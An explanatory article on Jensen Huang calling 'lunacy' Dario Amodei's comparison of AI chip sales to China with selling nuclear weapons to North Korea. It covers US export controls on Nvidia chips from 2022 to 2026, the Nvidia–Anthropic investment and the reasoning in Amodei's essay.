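# Jensen Huang's rejection of Dario Amodei's comparison of AI chip sales to selling nuclear weapons

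## AI chips and the rules on selling them to China, 2022 to early 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On 15 April 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel put a version of that remark to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". The clip spread widely, partly because Anthropic runs some of its models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had reportedly invested $10 billion in Anthropic.

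Huang co-founded Nvidia, a Californian company, in 1993. It began with graphics chips for video games and now earns most of its money from AI data centres. Its revenue for the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Amodei supports export controls, the US rules that ban the sale of listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Patel interviews researchers and executives at length. He told Huang that he was undecided about chip sales to China and liked to play devil's advocate; he had pressed Amodei from the opposite side.

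### What the chips do

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most of Nvidia's are graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary processor works quickly through a varied list of instructions, a few at a time. A GPU spreads the same kind of arithmetic over tens of thousands of small computing cores, according to the *Business* section of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report. This suits AI because a neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and using it means repeatedly multiplying those numbers by others.

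Developers need that arithmetic at two stages. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its numbers until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. "Compute" means the calculation available for either stage, and it depends on the number of chips a developer has, their speed and memory, and how long they run. More compute for training lets a company build a more capable model, or build the same one sooner, while more compute for inference lets it run more copies at once or have each copy work longer on a hard problem. Patel told Huang that American labs all name compute as their bottleneck, and that the heads of Chinese labs have said the same about their own labs.

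A chip's quality depends first on how finely a factory can make it. Manufacturers label each generation of their technology, called a process node, with a length in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one means a newer generation, which fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) into the same area and uses less electricity for the same work. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and Patel described Nvidia as the biggest customer for its 3 nm node. Export controls keep China from getting the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Patel therefore put Chinese factories at 7 nm, though Huang denied that this would hold them back much.

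An AI chip's speed depends partly on how quickly data reaches its processor. To produce each piece of an answer, a large model has to move billions of numbers out of memory, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked in layers right beside the processor. HBM's bandwidth, the speed at which it delivers data, often limits how fast a model runs. The links between chips can also limit speed, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Nvidia's customers connect as many as hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as a single computer. US officials have at different times used calculation speed, memory and links to set the legal limits on selling chips to China.

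Nvidia's position also depends on software. Developers program its chips using CUDA, a platform it introduced in 2006. More than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other tools. Programs tuned for CUDA need rework before they run well on a competitor's hardware. Huang called this ecosystem Nvidia's "great treasure" because whatever a programmer writes for CUDA will run on several hundred million GPUs already in use. Patel was less sure that it keeps the largest customers tied to Nvidia. He said they can afford to write their own low-level software, and Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Much of the policy argument is about whether CUDA would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform.

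Amodei's side argues that computing power is the scarce input for powerful AI and that the United States and its allies control most of the supply. It would deny advanced chips to China, a rival whose own factories cannot yet replace them. Huang's side argues that China will build its AI with or without American chips, and that the United States loses if China uses Chinese chips instead. It would give American buyers the newest products first but keep selling to China, so that Chinese developers, and everyone abroad who uses their models, stay dependent on AI built on American chips and software, which Huang and US officials call the American tech stack.

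Between 2022 and early 2026 US policy moved a good part of the way from Amodei's view towards Huang's.

### The first controls, and the chips built to fit them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on AI chips. It keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations, and a separate Entity List of organisations that cannot be sold controlled American technology without one. It also announces in advance how it will judge applications. An exporter can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review may end in approval or refusal.

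In late August 2022 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD said that the US Commerce Department had restricted exports of their advanced chips, including the A100, then Nvidia's standard data-centre chip, The Express Tribune reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out broader rules on 7 October. The bureau added high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the control list, and required a licence for goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. To limit China's own chip production, it also restricted chipmaking equipment, sales to Chinese factories producing logic chips at roughly 16 nm or below, and the help that Americans could give such factories. The equipment rules took effect on 7 October, the rules on American personnel on 12 October and the chip rules on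 21 October.

The bureau justified the rules by writing that China used such technology to produce advanced military systems "including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Officials had therefore linked chips to weapons of mass destruction more than three years before Amodei spoke. Their link was looser than his comparison, because they treated chips as a tool for building the weapons.

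Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips. The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on link speed, so the company limited the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and offered the modified chip in China as the A800. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* gives the specifications. Nvidia modified the next-generation H100 in a similar way to make the H800. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" for reduced control and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The A800 did meet the test, but the test still allowed Nvidia to sell capable chips. Fortune (2023) described the change as a clever tweak and a fresh label, and Fortune (2024) judged that the new chips still offered the same advanced capabilities.

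The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its test for chip licences on 17 October 2023, dropping link speed as a criterion (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). From 16 November, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the 2022 performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", roughly the amount of calculation per unit of chip area. The density limit makes it harder to replace one controlled chip with several small ones that each stay under the performance threshold. For certain chips just below these limits, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

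The 2023 package also dealt with diversion, the movement of controlled chips to prohibited buyers or countries. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, now needed a licence wherever it took delivery. Without that provision, a Chinese firm could have bought chips through a foreign subsidiary. The bureau also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List.

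Nvidia told investors that the new thresholds covered the A100 and H100, both of the versions made for China, and even a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Within four months, the rules had hurt Nvidia's sales in China. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said in February 2024 that China accounted for a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue, Fortune reported. The share had once been as much as a quarter.

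### The H20, blocked in April 2025 and licensed in August

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 but has much less computing power. The analyst Richard Windsor estimated its throughput at 14% of the H100's, according to Mobile World Live. Its memory and its links to other chips were still fast, and the 2023 thresholds did not limit the speed of either. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025.

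On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) said in a stock-market filing that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the restriction also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Nvidia eventually booked a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, $1 billion less than it had first expected. Windsor thought the company was unlikely to find buyers elsewhere for so limited a chip.

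The block lasted about four months, until the US government granted licences in August 2025 for some H20 sales to certain customers in China. The licences alone did not restore the business. They produced about $60 million of revenue, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in the same Nvidia annual report. That was little more than one per cent of what the chip had earned in its last quarter before the block.

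Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market went from 95% to zero. He told Patel, more loosely, that the company used to have a very large share and no longer did. The zero makes sense only for advanced AI chips sold into China after April 2025. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists $19.7 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, for the year to January 2026, down from $25.0 billion the year before. Those totals cover all of Nvidia's products, including H20s sold before the block, and they count hardware that Chinese companies receive in other countries.

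The same accounts show that revenue from Chinese customers doubled, from $12.3 billion to $25.0 billion, in the financial year after the 2023 tightening, so it did not decline steadily after 2022. Revenue from China fell in the year of the H20 block, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65%.

### The H200 and the government's 25%

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It is a Hopper chip, an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia had not reduced its performance for Chinese buyers. But it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. The newer Blackwell generation already made up most of the company's data-centre revenue, and Vera Rubin was due to follow later in 2026.

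The formal rule appeared on 13 January 2026 and took effect on 15 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a "total processing performance" of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a score based on the number of operations a chip performs each second and the length of the numbers it works on. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip just under the limits and sell it only in China, as it did with the A800 and the H20 under earlier rules.

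To get the more lenient review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- American buyers come first. Supply in the United States is sufficient, no American order will wait because of the export, and the work will not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a newer generation meant for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
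- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. This matters because anyone can rent compute over the internet without owning a chip. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries.
- An independent laboratory, with its headquarters and its testing in the United States, will check samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described.

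Controls on military users remain in force. The easing does not apply outside China, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial. The bureau expected about 100 additional licence applications a year.

The US government needed a separate measure to collect the 25%, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 14 January Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and other domestic uses are exempt. The proclamation doesn't mention sales to China, but Nvidia explained the connection in its annual report. Its licence requires every H200 to be inspected in the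 United States before it goes to a Chinese customer, so the chips must first enter the country, where they incur the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation doesn't allow it for this tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's own argument. In 2022 Alan Estevez, who then held the same post, described his "north star" as keeping sensitive technology with military uses away from China's armed forces and security services. The new rule reflected that concern in its volume cap, customer screening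 and ban on military users, but the bureau now treated a sale to China as something that could itself serve national security. Amodei replied with his nuclear comparison the same month.

In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific customers in China. When Nvidia filed its annual report on 25 February, it had earned nothing under the licensing programme and did not know whether any of the chips would be allowed into China. Its forecast to investors that month assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, and it repeated that assumption in August.

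## 2025: the two companies quarrel in public, then Nvidia invests in Anthropic

Amodei argued for keeping AI chips out of China a year before he compared selling them to selling nuclear weapons. He made the argument in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had recently released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company said the final training run of the model R1 was built on had cost under $6 million. Many people reasoned that if strong AI could be built that cheaply, companies would need fewer chips, and the American export controls had failed. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January.

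Amodei thought this misread the trend. According to McKay's summary in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, he considered DeepSeek's models impressive but not unexpected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year as engineers find better methods. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months old, for less money, roughly in line with that trend.

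Amodei's argument for the controls started from how companies use such savings. A more capable model is worth so much, he wrote, that when a lab's training costs fall, it spends as much as before, or more, to get a better model. Cheaper training therefore raises the demand for chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he thought it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

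American companies would have chips on that scale, but it was unclear whether Chinese companies would. If Chinese companies got them, both countries would have such AI, which Amodei called a bipolar world, a forecast that Windows Central highlighted. He feared that China could then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models, at least for a time, and they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He wrote that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but could hardly hide ten or a hundred billion, so well-enforced controls would determine which outcome occurred. He also wanted the controls to cover the H20, which US officials blocked ten weeks later.

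Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the same day, argued nearly the opposite, that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to get more out of limited computing resources. The two readings are partly compatible, because a shortage can push a lab to do more with each chip, and the same lab would still do better with those methods and more chips. They differ on which effect is larger. DeepSeek's success alone cannot settle that, since nobody knows what the company would have built with free access to American hardware.

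Amodei's point about spending has held up well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion by October 2026. Huang too said in early 2025 that investors had misread DeepSeek and that demand for compute would grow. The last step of Amodei's argument is weaker because it treats American chips as the only route to a frontier model, and Anthropic itself has described another. Tarun Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that Chinese labs compensate for their shortage of compute with distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A lab that can copy part of an American model's ability needs fewer chips to stay close behind, though Chhabra took this as a reason to protect the models as well, not to sell the chips.

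### Lobsters, baby bumps and an "outrageous lie"

The companies first clashed openly over the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and which was due to take effect on 15 May. The rule let close allies buy AI chips almost freely, kept China and other countries under arms embargoes shut out, and capped sales to everyone else. On 30 April Anthropic backed the rule but asked the government to lower the number of chips that buyers in the capped countries could get without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it mentioned chips hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and packed alongside live lobsters.

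An Nvidia spokesperson answered that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in such ways. Customs officers had caught people using both methods, but the goods were ordinary computer processors and graphics cards. Nvidia was right that people do not smuggle data-centre servers under their clothes. However, it did not address Anthropic's larger claim that controlled chips were reaching China through intermediaries, which Anthropic's examples did little to support. The Trump administration announced in mid-May that it would rescind the rule.

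By June the argument had moved from chips to Amodei himself. He had warned in May that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. When asked about this at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Huang added that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open.

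Amodei replied on 30 July on the *Big Technology* podcast. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei rejected the charge that he believes nobody else can build AI safely and "therefore wants to control the entire industry". He called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and denied ever saying anything like it. He was also angry at being labelled a "doomer". His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% a few years later, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent the benefits of technology can be.

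So the "lie" was about Amodei's motives for warning about AI, not about China or chips. The wording was also stronger than Huang's in Paris, because it turned an opinion about who should build AI into a plan to take over an industry. Amodei's public positions did not fit the charge well, since they would make little sense for a company that wanted to be the only one building AI. He had argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that he wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic as well as other developers.

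Rules may still suit Anthropic better than its competitors, even if Anthropic obeys them too. Nvidia's spokesperson made roughly that complaint to Lichtenberg, accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Open-source AI here means models that anyone can download and run. Amodei had called the subject a "red herring" on the podcast, arguing that publishing a model doesn't let people read how it works as they can with ordinary software. Nvidia has its own reason to care about such models, because developers who download them still need chips to run them. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The Information described the purchase as an attempt to build a counterweight to Anthropic.

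### The $10 billion, pledged and paid

Less than four months after the podcast, the two companies were partners. On 18 November 2025 Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a joint deal with money moving in both directions:

- Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, as Bowden (2025), in *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic*, reported.
- Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which would run the work on Nvidia's chips. It could contract for more, up to one gigawatt. (Data-centre companies measure capacity by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)
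- Nvidia's and Anthropic's engineers would work together to make Claude run better on Nvidia's hardware and to fit future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's needs. Anthropic's initial commitment covered up to a gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.
- Microsoft would offer Claude to Azure's customers and keep it in its Copilot assistants. This made Claude the only leading model available from all three big cloud companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025).

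Some of Nvidia's investment comes back to it, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys the chips from Nvidia. The Azure order alone was three times the most Nvidia had offered to invest, although Microsoft spends part of that money on buildings and power and keeps part as profit.

The widely reported $10 billion was a maximum. Nvidia told shareholders that autumn that it had agreed to invest up to that amount, "subject to certain closing conditions" (quoted in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a newsletter piece on the companies' filings by Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic received at least some of the money in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists Nvidia and Microsoft among the participants in that month's round, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying the round included "a portion"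 of what the two had promised. Neither gives Nvidia's share. Reports of a $10 billion investment in Anthropic came up in Patel's April interview with Huang, and in June Fortune (2026) still described the money as committed.

The value of any shares bought in February then rose quickly. In May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. By September Nvidia was discussing buying up to $10 billion more in shares when Anthropic went public, according to *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 26 October Anthropic filed to go public. From the filing, Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised up to then and $131 billion still in hand. Nvidia's whole pledge, if paid by that date, would be about 7% of the money raised.

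An amended filing in November settled Nvidia's part in Anthropic's listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, including $10 billion each for Nvidia and Google. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, so Nvidia's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares, or 0.91% of the company.

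Cape Fear Advisors connect the November purchase to the money Nvidia promised a year earlier, and say that the connection is their own. If Nvidia paid part of that pledge in February, less than $10 billion of it would have been left, so at least some of the November purchase must have been new money. The South Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 현금 2,127억 달러 확보해도 2030년까지 컴퓨팅 대금 절반 못 채운다*, calls all of it additional and cites an estimated stake of $45 billion. That figure is plausible if Nvidia had paid its full pledge early in the year. Going by the valuations in between, a share bought in February had a little more than tripled in value by the listing, which would turn $10 billion into about $33 billion before the new purchase. But whoever made the estimate may have assumed full payment.

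### What Huang told Patel about missing Anthropic

In April 2026, before the conversation turned to China, Patel asked Huang why Anthropic did most of its computing on chips from companies other than Nvidia. Anthropic had just announced a very large order for TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom. The choice was odd because Nvidia claimed that its own chips gave the best performance for the money.

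Huang answered that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that it alone accounted for the growth of Google's TPUs and of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. He said Anthropic had chosen those chips because of its need for funding. A new AI lab needed billions of dollars before it could earn much. Venture capital firms would not risk that much, so only a supplier could provide it. Google and Amazon had made huge early investments in Anthropic, which used their compute in return. Huang said he had not understood at the time that labs had no other option. "So that was my miss," he told Patel, adding that he would not repeat the mistake. He was now "delighted to be an investor" and thought Anthropic's existence was good for the world.

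Patel pressed him on why Nvidia, with all its cash, had not done this when the labs were worth a tenth as much. Huang gave two reasons that are somewhat at odds: he had misjudged what the labs needed, and Nvidia could not have helped even if he had understood, because it had never made outside investments of that size. The second reason is hard to accept for the later part of the period. Amazon invested its billions in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia made a profit of nearly $30 billion in the year to January 2024. Nvidia had also joined smaller funding rounds for other AI developers in 2023. Huang gave a more plausible explanation when he said that such a deal "wasn't in our sensibility".

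Filings from late 2026 show that investment and customer purchases are closely linked. The figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus, as collected in the earlier newsletter piece and by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*.

| Supplier | Stake after the November 2026 listing | Anthropic's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, and up to 23.6% if it converts all its notes | at least $110.0 billion |
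| Google | 13.4% | at least about $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $1 billion of shares bought at the listing, plus any earlier holding | at least $47.2 billion |
| Nvidia | 0.91% bought at the listing, plus any earlier holding | indirect, through cloud companies that use its chips |

The pattern fits Huang's account but does not show that the investments caused the orders. His explanation also makes Nvidia's chips look better, since it implies that Anthropic went elsewhere because it needed an investor, not because it preferred another product. Patel suggested a simpler motive, saving money. Nvidia's gross margin is about 70%, so a competing chip can be a good deal even if it is considerably worse. Huang replied that makers of custom chips have margins of about 65%, which would leave little to save, but neither man gave Anthropic's actual costs.

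### Who gains from what

Huang and Amodei can do business without accepting each other's policies, though many people who saw the April clip thought the investment made their quarrel absurd. Huang was dismissing the views of a man whose company he had backed, and Amodei had taken money from a firm whose sales he likened to arming North Korea. Amodei objects to Chinese buyers having the chips, but he has never objected to Nvidia making them, and he wants as many as he can get for Anthropic. Huang's investments will include companies whose chief executives disagree with him because Nvidia, he told Patel, tries to support every developer of large models and does not pick winners: "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them."

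The timing also suggests that the money didn't buy anyone's silence. Amodei made his nuclear comparison in January 2026, two months after the deal and some weeks before the February round closed. He was attacking a decision that allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China while Nvidia still owed Anthropic money. Nvidia took part in the round anyway. The shares it bought in November are non-voting, so they gave it no say over what Anthropic tells Congress.

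As business partners, both companies benefit if Anthropic grows. Nvidia gets orders, learns in detail what a leading lab needs from Nvidia's next chips, and holds shares that have risen in value. Anthropic gets capital and another source of compute, which it needs because customer demand has repeatedly exceeded what it could supply.

Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests differ over China. If the market reopened and H20 sales returned to their pace just before the block, Nvidia's annual sales there could exceed the most it had pledged to invest in Anthropic. In October 2025, according to Brussels Report, Huang said he could not imagine any policymaker thinking it a good idea to make America "lose one of the largest markets in the world". He presents Nvidia's loss of that market as a loss for America, which it may be, but Nvidia bears it first.

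Controls benefit Anthropic less directly. Chinese labs offer cheap models that compete with Claude, and they would have more compute to train and run them if they could buy chips freely. Restricting Nvidia's sales to China may also leave more factory capacity for buyers in the United States, and Anthropic is one of the largest. Chhabra was open about the commercial side, saying that Chinese labs "freeload off of American frontier AI labs' investment and innovation". Anthropic also gives other reasons for controls. It has written that surveillance and repression have always required many people, and that powerful AI could free the Chinese Communist Party from that limit.

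These reasons may be both sincere and profitable. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei had argued that democracies should secure a lead in AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips, and then share the benefits widely. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for *ChinaTalk* after the DeepSeek release, raised the tension between hoping that AI will help people everywhere and keeping chips from a large share of them. Anthropic also gave up paying customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have kept them, but Anthropic may also have acted partly out of self-interest, since those customers might have used Claude to train competing models.

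A speaker's stake in a question makes his statements about it less informative. If Nvidia's chief executive would say "China will manage without our chips" whether or not it were true, his saying it is almost no evidence about China, and a listener has to look at Chinese factories, data centres and models instead. The same goes for Anthropic's chief executive when he says that American chips are decisive. Having a stake doesn't show that either man is wrong. People with a stake in a question often know more about it than anyone else, and Huang knows the chip industry very well.

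Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Huang had nothing obvious to gain by admitting to Patel that he had misunderstood how AI labs raise money. Amodei conceded, in an essay defending the export controls, that a Chinese lab working under them had come within a year of the American frontier.

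## January 2026: Amodei compares chip sales to selling nuclear weapons

On 20 January 2026, five days after the H200 rule took effect, Amodei criticized it in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said shipping the chips would be a big mistake. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

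Amodei's spoken sentence was longer and looser than that. He called the policy "a bit like, I don't know, like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and added "and bragging, oh yeah, Boeing made the case", according to International Business Times UK. TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) have "casings" instead of "case". Micklethwait also asked whether David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, was "basically arming the Chinese", according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026). Amodei declined to name anyone and said that the policy was "not well-advised".

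On Monday 26 January, Amodei made the comparison again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI in general. He wrote that defending chip sales to China is "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" while "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing" and concluding that the US is "winning". A ban on these sales is one of the essay's main remedies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

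Amodei made both the nuclear weapons comparison and the boast about Boeing at Davos, and repeated them in his essay six days later, after the Davos remark had made headlines. In the essay he removed "I don't know" and added the word "winning". Some later reports, such as one carried by Finviz, trace the comparison to the essay alone. Others, such as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), shortened the Davos remark and left out Boeing, which can make it look as if Amodei first added the boast in the essay.

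### The argument behind the comparison

The reasoning is spread over several parts of the essay. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that outperforms the best human experts may be only one or two years away.
2. A state that controls such AI could dominate other countries and its own people.
3. Chips are the main bottleneck in building it.
4. The United States is several years ahead of China in making advanced chips, and powerful AI will probably arrive within those years.
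5. Selling chips to China now therefore gives up the American lead when it matters most.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He bases his forecast on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. He also points out that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model. He gives powerful AI only a "decent chance" of arriving within one or two years, thinks it very likely within a few years, and allows that progress might be much slower.

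The second premise explains why Amodei chose nuclear weapons for his comparison. He asked readers to imagine advising a government on national security when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027, able to take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. At Davos he put the number as high as 100 million, all "under the control of one country or another", according to the transcript in PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy': Anthropic's CEO takes a potshot at Nvidia*. A government could use them for autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda, and strategy. China worried Amodei most, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

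Amodei was not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that nobody would answer a swarm of drones with a nuclear strike. Amodei conceded that all of this might prove infeasible, but thought the stakes were too high to count on that. So he compared chip sales to selling nuclear weapons because he thought China could use the chips to build something that might rival or even defeat a nuclear arsenal.

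On the third premise, Amodei called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He told Micklethwait that the heads of Chinese AI companies say the chip embargo is holding them back. But Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind said at the same Davos meeting that China's technology was just months behind America's. Both men could be right, since Amodei's "many years" referred to making chips. Still, if China is years behind in chips and only months behind in AI, its labs must have found other ways to get chips or to manage with fewer. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei disputed that they were so close, saying that DeepSeek had tuned its models to do well on standard tests and that Anthropic had almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model. Anthropic's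 record on deals is weak evidence, because many of its corporate customers might avoid a Chinese supplier however good its models were.

The fourth premise is about timing. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies could delay them by a few years at most, after which they would make their own. He wanted democracies to use this time to develop AI more carefully. He argued that if they slowed down without such a lead, authoritarian countries would keep going. He therefore also saw the chip ban as a measure against AI accidents, including those at American companies.

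The argument is therefore strongest if powerful AI comes soon. If it took fifteen years, Chinese factories might have caught up, and the ban would make little difference by then. Amodei anticipated this and wrote that he would oppose sales even on a much longer timeline, since they would give China's AI industry "a big boost" in the meantime. That may be a good reason to restrict trade with a rival, but giving its industry a boost is not comparable to selling it nuclear weapons.

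Amodei wrote about selling chips "to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but the January rule his essay criticises allows sales to screened commercial customers and excludes military users. His argument therefore also assumes that the party can use whatever Chinese companies buy.

### Why Boeing

Just before the comparison, Amodei criticised a defence of chip sales, that "spreading our tech stack around the world" lets America win some "general, unspecified economic battle". He used Boeing to mock this argument. In his comparison, North Korea has a working nuclear missile and Americans congratulate themselves because Boeing made the shell. The AI equivalent would be taking comfort that a Chinese system threatening the United States contains Nvidia hardware.

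Defenders of the H200 decision had more specific reasons than Amodei gave them credit for. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that sales would move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, help fund research on the next generation of chips, and keep leading Chinese AI companies reliant on US technology. ITIF added that cutting American firms off from the Chinese market only speeds up China's progress. It objected to the government's 25% fee because the fee worked against these goals. Amodei's Boeing remark does not address the argument about research funding.

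In the footnote on longer timelines, Amodei answered the point about reliance by writing that the United States cannot get China "addicted" to its chips because China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another". Chinese policy gives this claim some support. Brussels Report, which favours selling, notes that in August 2025 China asked its publicly owned computing hubs to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers.

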